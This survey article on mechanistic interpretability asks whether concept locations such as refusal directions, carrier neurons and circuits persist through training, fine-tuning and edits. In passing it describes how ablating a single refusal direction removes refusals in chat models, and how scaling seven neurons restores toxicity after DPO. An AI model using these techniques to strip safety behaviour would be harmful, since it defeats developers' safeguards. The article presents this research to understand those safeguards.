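# Does a concept stay in the same place inside a neural network when the network is edited?

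## What it means for a concept to have a location in a network

Mechanistic interpretability explains how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the parts inside it. Researchers in the field often report where in a network something happens, such as which neurons respond to a programming keyword, which direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or which few components pick the right name for the end of a sentence. A concept's location is the direction, or the set of neurons, attention heads or layers, that a specified method identifies as carrying the concept. Knowing a concept's location can be useful. For example, if a developer knows which weights make a chatbot decline dangerous requests, they might freeze those weights and train the rest of the network on new material without losing the safe behaviour.

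That plan works only if the location stays the same, but developers often change networks by training them further, removing parts to make them cheaper to run, or trying to erase unwanted knowledge. Experiments can test whether a concept keeps its location after such edits, but the question is ambiguous because researchers locate concepts in several ways.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it, so the list is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call it the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single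 Direction*, with the token positions left out, layer $l$ does this:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)})$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still experiment on, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The activation depends on the input, but the vector is part of the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the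 next.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Only the differences between logits affect the choice of token. If one token's logit is $d$ higher than another's, the network gives it $e^d$ times the other's probability.

### Four ways to find a concept

A concept, in most of this research, is whatever property a researcher can use to sort examples into two piles. A review is positive or negative; the word "for" opens a loop in a program or does something else. The concept that matters most for safety is refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and to answer the others, and a researcher can easily collect requests of both kinds and watch what the model does. (The label runs together the harmfulness of the request and the model's act of declining it. In most collections of prompts the two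 coincide.)

One way to locate a concept is to find the neurons that respond to it. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, studied 169 pieces of Python grammar in a model with 147,456 neurons. For each neuron, Wilam took the average activation on prompts where a token such as "for" played its grammatical role and subtracted the average on prompts where the same token appeared outside that role. The 5% of neurons with the largest differences (7,373 neurons) were the construct's "carriers". The 5% cutoff is a choice, and a neuron can respond strongly to a concept without affecting what the model does with it.

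Another approach ignores individual neurons and looks for a direction in the residual stream. The usual recipe is the difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the residual-stream vectors at some layer $l$ within each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

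Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with 128 training requests of each kind. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and for each token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer, then kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on anything else. Removing the stream's component along this single direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method with 450 prompts of each kind and scales the resulting vector to length one.

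The phrase "the refusal direction" now looks too simple, though. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Yet pushing the model along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, and which one was used mostly changed how it refused. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the time in categories unrelated to safety. The direction a researcher finds therefore depends partly on which prompts they average over.

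The best direction for a concept also depends on what the direction is used for. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether a concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each number in the stream by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Steering means adding a vector to the stream to change the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering. Unlike the difference of means, a good probe corrects for how widely the examples scatter around their averages, and this correction tilts it away from the direction that changes the model's output most.

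Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, advises against treating directions as concepts at all. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Because the vector was optimised to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often a difference of means would behave the same way. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a defensible account of why averages should be more natural than optimised vectors. At the least, finding the same direction twice is weak evidence that it has the same effect both times.

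Ablation tests which components a network depends on. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over other inputs, and measures how much worse the network performs. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1.

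Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Such a set of components, with the connections between them, is a circuit. Its main line has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name, here "John", has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use that signal to turn the attention of later heads away from the repeated name.
3. "Name mover" heads, near the end of the network, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

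The result of an ablation depends on how it is done. Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zero gave noisy results, probably because later parts of the network rely on its average output as a constant. They therefore replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. Ablating components one at a time can also mislead. The model still did the task well when any single MLP layer after the first was ablated, but it could not do the task when all of them were ablated together.

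The remaining approach looks for weights, rather than activations, that change the network's behaviour when edited. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding such "safety regions". Each method builds regions from a different kind of element: individual weights, neurons (whole rows or columns of a weight matrix), consecutive layers, or entries of a LoRA update (a small add-on that developers train in place of the full weights). Li and colleagues ran each method on ten sets of harmful questions and divided the number of elements common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in any of them, so a perfectly stable region would score 1. Most settings scored between 0.28 and 0.72, and one scored 0.01. They could not reproduce the layer method. When they removed the elements that also mattered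 for ordinary questions, the scores fell, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18.

That measure is strict, since a weight drops out of the common set if even one of the ten datasets misses it. Still, nobody had edited the networks between measurements, so the locations shifted because the datasets used to find them were different. Wilam found a smaller shift of the same kind and accounted for it in the method. Two batches of prompts from the same design, run on the same trained network, gave carrier sets that overlapped by 0.84, so any claim that training moved a concept has to show an overlap lower than that.

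### Four things that can stay fixed

"The location did not change" can mean that the same units carry the concept, that the same direction separates it, that a probe can still read the information, or that the network still follows the same algorithm. A toy network shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false.

In a toy example, a layer has two neurons and the residual stream has only two numbers. Neuron 1 has activation 2 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one, and its output vector is (1, 0). Neuron 2 always has activation 0. The stream is therefore (2, 0) on harmful requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0). A probe that answers "harmful" whenever the first number exceeds 1 is always right. A later layer uses the same number to raise the logit for a refusal. Now suppose further training changes the network in one of four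 ways, and we test each version on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| What training changed | Same unit? | Same direction? | Accuracy of the old probe | Accuracy of the best new linear probe | Same algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 takes over from neuron 1, with output vector (1, 0) | no | yes | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Neuron 1's output vector becomes (0, 1), and the later layer uses the second number | yes | no | 50% | 100% | yes |
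| Neuron 1's activations scatter: −1 or 5 on harmful requests, −3 or 3 on harmless ones | yes | yes | 50% | 75% | yes |
| A later attention head that looks for banned words now triggers refusal, and nothing uses neuron 1 | yes | yes | 100% | 100% | no |

In the second row, the direction has turned by 90 degrees. The old probe classifies every request as harmless, although a new probe could still recover all the information. In the third row, the two averages are still 2 and 0, so the difference of means is unchanged, but no threshold sorts more than three quarters of the requests correctly. The last row is the difficult one for safety work, because every measurement at the original layer is unchanged even though the neuron no longer affects refusal. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to prefer circuits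 to probes, because a probe can pick up features that the model does not use.

In real networks, too, the components involved can change while a concept stays readable or a procedure stays the same. In Wilam's code model, the carriers were still changing at the last checkpoint, after two trillion tokens of training, while a linear probe could identify the constructs with a median accuracy of 0.998 to 0.999. Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object task through the training of the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints, and found that individual heads gained and lost their roles but the three-step procedure remained. Describing the first result as "the concept moved" and the second as "the mechanism is stable" is consistent, because the first description refers to the components and the second to the procedure.

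Techniques that rely on a concept's location require different things to stay constant. Freezing a set of neurons assumes that the same neurons remain responsible for the concept. Reusing an old probe on a newer version of the model assumes that the concept keeps the same direction, with a similar spread of activations around it. Training a new probe requires only that the information is still present in a form the probe can read.

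### Change within a forward pass and change through training

Networks can shift work between components on two very different time scales. The faster shift happens within a forward pass, a single run from input to output that produces a token. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, what they called "backup" heads, which normally do not copy the name, immediately began to do so. The weights of these later heads had not changed, but their output did because the residual stream they received no longer included the name movers' contribution. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a component's direct effect (what the component itself adds to the output) can differ from its total effect, which includes the responses of later components.

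The slower shift is a change in the weights. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Tigges and colleagues found a head in layer 4 that began name-moving after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the task. Representational drift, a term from neuroscience, is this kind of change in the neurons or directions that carry a concept while behaviour stays the same.

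In both cases, roughly speaking, one head stops contributing and another does its job. But if the experimenter lifts the ablation, the backup heads return to their old behaviour on the next input, whereas a checkpoint from later in training has no earlier arrangement to return to. An ablation experiment alone therefore cannot show that a concept has moved in the lasting sense. The two processes may still be connected. Tigges and colleagues thought it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance steady while heads change roles during training, but they left the question open.

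### Are single neurons meaningful units?

For several years, the common view was that neurons are not sensible units to count when locating a concept. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

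Some researchers have since defended the neuron as a unit of analysis. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that, in one open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

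Two November papers provide firmer measurements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the output rather than what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of one model's expert-layer neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons do mix unrelated functions.

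The most useful objection is to the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the zeroing test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% allowance. Within each of the four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear meaning, a list that long is an unwieldy location. A neuron's meaning can also change during training. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" with more training, and ended up responding to "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent.

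## Which neurons carry a concept while training continues

A language model's weights change at every training step, over hundreds of thousands of steps, even when nobody is trying to alter a particular concept. The set of neurons that carries a concept might settle once the model has learned it, or it might keep changing while the model's behaviour stays the same. We need to know how much it changes in ordinary training to have a baseline for judging any deliberate edit.

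### Drift in the brain

Neuroscientists were the first to observe the second possibility, which is called representational drift. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues tracked several hundred cells in the parietal cortex of mice for a month as the mice navigated a virtual maze. According to a review, *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, the relationship between a cell's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed over weeks. Different cells became informative about the mouse's place in the maze, while the statistics of the whole population stayed similar.

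Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed long recordings from the same region. The drift was far more constrained than expected by chance, which makes it easier to recover the animal's position and movement from a weighted sum of the cells' activities. But part of the drift still made any sum with fixed weights less accurate over time.

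Representations drift much less in some brain regions than in others. In visual cortex, the tuning of cells to the orientation of lines seems stable for weeks, but in piriform cortex the representation of an odour drifts over days unless the animal smells it often. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* reviews both findings.

### A code model whose carriers never settled

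Wilam looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with public checkpoints, by following 169 Python constructs from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens of training. A construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons that respond most to its role. Before reading the data, Wilam wrote down a prediction that the carriers would stop changing at some point for most constructs. They did not stop changing for any of the 169.

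*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures noise with two batches of prompts. Both use the same eight templates for each construct but differ in variable names, nesting and surrounding code, which occur at rates taken from 253,398 real Python files. The two batches give carrier sets that differ by about 16% at a single checkpoint, so Wilam subtracts that share from the difference between two checkpoints and counts only what is left.

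The model's behaviour settled early in training. For 16 of the constructs, Python's grammar largely determines the next token at some position. For example, a colon must follow "for x in y". The model's loss at these positions reached its lowest level within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. Of the 24 loss curves that Wilam could follow, 20 were flat from then on and 4 rose.

The model's reliance on its current carriers grew for much longer. Wilam set the carriers' activations to zero and compared the increase in loss with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third. The effect varied a lot between constructs. For "try" it was 5.95 nats, enough to lower the correct token's probability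 from about 92% to under 1%.

Wilam found no construct whose carriers stopped changing, though the change slowed. Wilam compared checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart and found that, beyond the noise, 53% of a typical construct's carriers changed at the start of the long flat stretch and 35% in the last comparison the data allowed. To test whether the method could detect settling, Wilam inserted artificial settlings into the data. The method detected over 99% of the abrupt ones placed at up to 1.5 trillion tokens and over 99% of the gradual ones placed at up to 500 billion. It detected none of the gradual ones placed at 1 trillion or later, so some constructs may have been slowly settling near the end.

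Wilam also changed the rule for what counts as "settled" after seeing the data. That would normally be suspicious, but it matters little here because only 12 or 13 of the 169 constructs would have counted as settled under the original rule, all of them at late checkpoints that happened to have an unusually close neighbour for comparison.

The old carriers lost at least part of their function. At the end of training, Wilam zeroed the set measured at 84 billion tokens, when 14% of those neurons were still carriers. The loss rose by 0.14 nats more than with random neurons (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42). Wilam concludes that whichever neurons are current carry the function, but only 14 constructs had an old set to test, and an interval that barely includes zero doesn't show that the old neurons had stopped contributing. Removing the old set raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current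 one (interval 0.11 to 0.77), which supports the weaker claim that the current neurons carry more of the function than the old ones.

When a neuron left a set between neighbouring checkpoints, it later returned to that set in 57% of 18 million cases, against 17% for comparable neurons that were outside the set at the same moment. The median absence was 10,000 steps. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's response fell by more than the noise, and these neurons also returned at more than three times the comparison rate, so neurons hovering around the 5% cutoff don't explain the returns. But no earlier set ever reassembled. Wilam pictures a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, from which training keeps selecting different ones.

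Part of the change was systematic. OpenCoder's tokenizer treats an indented "for" and an unindented one as unrelated tokens. During training, the overlap between the neurons that carry loops beginning with each token rose from 44% to 59% of the maximum that the noise permits, so which neurons carried a loop came to depend more on the construct's role and less on the particular token.

Linear probes reached near-perfect accuracy on these constructs at three trained checkpoints, but a new probe was trained for each checkpoint. In an untrained network, a probe on the residual stream had a median accuracy of only 0.653. These results show that the information stayed readable, but not whether a probe trained at an earlier checkpoint would still have worked at a later one.

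Whether this is drift in the neuroscientists' sense depends on what counts as stable behaviour. The model's loss was flat where the grammar allows only one token, but its loss on the training corpus kept falling, so the neurons that carry "for" may have changed because the model was still learning other things. *Stability through plasticity* describes a similar difficulty in animals, where experiments can hardly separate drift from ongoing learning if the learning causes the drift.

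### Why the weights might keep moving

A network can go on changing after it has learned a task if many settings of its weights perform the task equally well. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked this out for a very simple network. It multiplies an input $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix $U$ to get the hidden activations, and multiplies those by a matrix $W$ to get the output. Its task is to reproduce the input, and training minimises the squared error plus a weight-decay penalty, which is $\gamma/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. For any rotation $Q$,

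$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = WU\mathbf{x} = (WQ)(Q^{-1}U)\mathbf{x}$$

so rotating the hidden activations and then undoing the rotation changes neither the output nor the penalty. Suppose there are two inputs and two hidden units, and that at first each input activates only its own unit. After a rotation of 90 degrees, the inputs have swapped units. Every angle in between performs the task equally well, so the equally good settings form something like the floor of a valley in the space of all possible weights.

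Ordinary training moves the weights along this floor. Each update depends on a randomly drawn example, so its direction is slightly random. If an update pushes the weights up the side of the valley, the average loss rises and later updates tend to push them back down. The weights therefore stay close to the floor, at a distance whose variance is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Movement along the floor leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing reverses it and the steps add up to a random walk.

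In this network an update has a component along the floor only while the weights are slightly off it. The size of a step along the floor is proportional to $\eta$ times the distance from the floor. The speed of a random walk depends on the average squared step, which is proportional to $\eta^2$ times that variance, or $\eta^3$. For inputs with $n$ independent, normally distributed components, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that the representation of an input rotates at a rate of

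$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2)$$

Halving the learning rate thus makes the drift eight times slower. Without weight decay ($\gamma = 0$) there is no drift, because the network can reproduce every input exactly and so no example changes the weights. The representation of an input that the network sees more often than the others also drifts more slowly, as those of familiar odours do in the piriform cortex.

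Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, found that this movement can have a direction. They trained a small nonlinear network to predict what an animal in a corridor would see next, added noise to the weight updates, and continued training long after the loss had levelled off. The share of hidden units that were ever active slowly fell, and the remaining ones became more specific to a position. Their explanation is that the region of low loss is wider in some places than in others. When noise pushes the weights out of this region, training brings them back slightly towards the wider part. Once the weights reach the widest part, they move only at random. Almost all of their 1,151 simulations, with various tasks and learning rules, showed a fast phase of learning followed by this much slower directed movement. Plain gradient descent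 without noise produced no change after the network had converged. In recordings of the mouse hippocampus from four laboratories, fewer cells were active but information per cell rose as the mice got used to a place, which fits the same pattern.

Either kind of movement causes problems for any fixed readout of the hidden layer. In deep linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that a linear decoder fitted once quickly loses accuracy as the weights move among equivalent solutions. The network's own later layers must also adapt. In a simulation in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance fell when the hidden weights drifted at random and the readout weights stayed frozen.

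OpenCoder fits the theory only in part. Wilam measured how far the weights of one layer moved and compared this with a random walk whose steps are independent. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% as far as such a walk would early in training and 30% as far late in training, so the steps increasingly cancelled out. This looks like a random walk confined to a shrinking region, which the simple theory does not account for. The carriers should also have changed at a steady speed under a constant learning rate, but they slowed down. Carriers of common constructs should have changed more slowly than carriers of rare ones, but Wilam found no such relationship (median rank correlation −0.07). Carriers did change more slowly on a short branch of training in which the learning rate decayed, but the developers changed the mix of training data at the same moment, so the dependence on the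 learning rate is still untested.

Wilam considers five causes and finds most support for the idea that many sets of neurons can perform the same function and that training moves among them. This fits the returning neurons and the steady readability well, but it doesn't explain the slowing. The directed phase that Ratzon and colleagues describe might explain it, since their network's representations also changed more and more slowly, but Wilam did not measure how wide the valley was. Another complication is that a transformer's neurons are nonlinear, so they can't be rotated freely without changing the output. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expected their main findings to carry over to nonlinear networks but did not prove it.

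Another possible cause is that new learning takes over neurons from older constructs. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reports a similar proposal for the brain, in which storing new memories overwrites old connections. Wilam's evidence for such a takeover is weak, and neurons that served many constructs actually changed the least. Training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, would help separate these explanations. Wilam proposes this experiment but has not run it.

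### Evidence that locations persist

Other studies have found more stability, some in the procedure a model uses and some in the components that carry it out. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main "successor" head, which helps continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role late in training, just as a head six layers later took it on. The researchers tested whether the three-step indirect-object procedure persisted by measuring how much of the model's performance depended on each step at each checkpoint. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and they didn't shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. Larger models also tended to keep the same components for longer.

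That stability begins only once the circuit has formed. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied an earlier stage of training, when Pythia models prefer the wrong name, the one that occurs twice. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that later suppresses this name barely did so at that stage. A circuit found at the end of training can therefore differ from the one that produced the model's earlier behaviour.

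Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied both the attention heads and the neurons that Pythia models use to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet". The models learned this within the first 2% of training. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the information from the subject to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the 11 models they trained or tested had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

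At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In the one-billion-parameter model, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in it when training ended at step 143,000. These neurons had kept the same function, but their information now passed through a different attention head.

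The clearest case of attention heads keeping the same function comes from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). Induction heads continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text reaches "A" again, they attend to the earlier "B". Xu studied a 124-million-parameter model whose developers switched its training data from FineWeb to OpenWebText, both collections of English web text. The same five heads passed Xu's test for induction before and after the switch, and their attention patterns barely changed. But the model was already well trained, the two collections are similar, and the second phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens, about one eighth of the gap between Wilam's closest checkpoints.

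Most of these results are compatible, because a procedure can persist after the heads that carry it out change, and a short run leaves little time for change. The persistent neurons that Yao and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with Wilam's results. Yao and colleagues chose a tiny set of neurons by their effect on the output, whereas Wilam chose thousands by how strongly they respond. Wilam also tried stricter cutoffs, down to the top 1% of neurons, and none of those sets stabilized either, but even the smallest contained hundreds of neurons.

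Choosing neurons by their effect doesn't guarantee stability, though. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, ranked neurons by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer to 906 questions about facts and word relations. In OLMo-7B, an ordinary dense model, the top 1% of MLP neurons overlapped by only about 9% between consecutive checkpoints late in training. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, the overlap was about 61%. The method can therefore detect a stable set where one exists. A model's architecture may matter as much as the choice of neurons, but the two models also had different training data, which could also help explain the difference. The study had no equivalent of Wilam's duplicate prompts, so some of the apparent change in the dense model could be noise.

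Wilam's study is the most careful measurement of the baseline so far, but it has a single author and covers one training run of one model. The prompts are synthetic Python, the claims about behaviour and reliance rest on 16 constructs, and the neurons on the list depend partly on how Wilam standardises their activations, though the rate of change hardly does. Even the closest checkpoints are 4.19 billion tokens apart, far more than most fine-tuning uses, so the turnover rates cannot be applied directly to a fine-tuned model. They apply most directly to a developer who locates a concept partway through pretraining and then continues training for tens of thousands of steps. If that model behaves like OpenCoder, the developer's list of carrier neurons will be badly out of date by the end, even if the model handles the concept exactly as before.

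## Components and circuits before and after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions, does arithmetic or refuses harmful requests. Components have less time to change than in pretraining, but the new examples push the model towards new behaviour. Several studies have compared the components that perform a task before and after fine-tuning. Their results depend on whether the model could already perform the task, and on whether the researchers counted attention heads, connections or single neurons.

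### Running the old circuit in the tuned model

One way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning is to find a circuit in the base model, switch off everything outside that circuit in the tuned model, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) did this for entity tracking, the ability to track which object is where. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ended with a phrase like "Box F contains the". Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

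To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they replaced the signal that one head sends to another with the signal from a prompt about random boxes and objects, and kept the heads for which this most reduced the probability of the right answer. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 remained, in four groups. One group appears to detect how the sentences are laid out, two find the position of the right object in the text and pass it on, and the last fetches the object from that position.

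Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with that head's average output and left all the MLP layers in place. A circuit's faithfulness is its accuracy under these conditions divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
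|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less, so the old circuit clearly still worked. In Goat and FLoat, it did better than the whole of Llama-7B. However, most of the accuracy counted in the faithfulness score of 0.89 was there before fine-tuning, so the score overstates how much of the improvement the old heads explain. Goat gained 16 percentage points, and the old circuit's 72 heads alone account for 7 of them.

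When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads had the same kinds of functions as the original ones, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism. As further evidence, they showed that copying the outputs of Goat's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B on the same prompts raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level.

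Rerunning an old circuit shows that it still works, but not that the tuned model relies on it alone. If fine-tuning had added a separate set of heads that could do the whole task, the old circuit would still score 1.00, because the test switches the new heads off. Researchers can detect such heads only by searching the tuned model again, or by ablating the old circuit in it and checking whether the behaviour survives. A developer who monitored only the original 72 heads in Goat would have missed about a hundred others that had begun to contribute.

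In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task itself and searched for the circuit again at seven points during training. After three passes through the data, the new circuit favoured the right name by 11.5 logits, and the original heads supplied all but 2.2 of them. After 100 passes, the margin was 26.65 logits, and the original heads supplied all but 0.41. Most of the improvement came from the original heads performing the same function more strongly.

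Some backup heads did change roles. In the original model, they copy the name only when the main heads are ablated. After three training passes, one of them copied the name routinely, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. Training can therefore make permanent a change that ablation produces only for a single forward pass.

### Less toxic text from the same toxic neurons

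In 2023 and 2024, several researchers came to see fine-tuning as a small change on top of abilities that a model already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned transformers on synthetic tasks. According to Prakash and colleagues, the study used models with known programs compiled into their weights, and found mainly that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities learned in pretraining. Instead, the models learned "wrappers", small changes in late layers fitted to each new task. Knowing the programs let the researchers check which abilities survived fine-tuning, but these models are far simpler than a language model trained on ordinary text.

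Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked a similar question about real text. They trained GPT-2 medium to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

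Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model in training gives the preferred continuation a higher probability, relative to the rejected one, than the original model did.

Before this training, Lee and colleagues had located toxicity in the network. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and picked out the neurons whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

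$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i g(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where the vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the neuron's output vector, and the function $g$ is close to zero for most negative inputs. The toxic neurons' vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ raise the probability of swear words and insults.

DPO reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed the toxic neurons. Their vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, as did all the model's other parameters. The neurons were less active because their input had changed. If a neuron's input weights $\mathbf{k}_i$ and its input $\mathbf{x}$ have a dot product of 1 for some prompt, and earlier layers now add a shift $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ with $\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}=-1.5$, the dot product falls to −0.5 and the neuron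 adds almost nothing. In GPT-2 medium, tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to such a shift.

Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons still worked by multiplying the $\mathbf{k}_i$ vectors of just seven of them by ten. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. A developer who checked only these neurons' weights would have seen almost no difference between the toxic model and the safer one.

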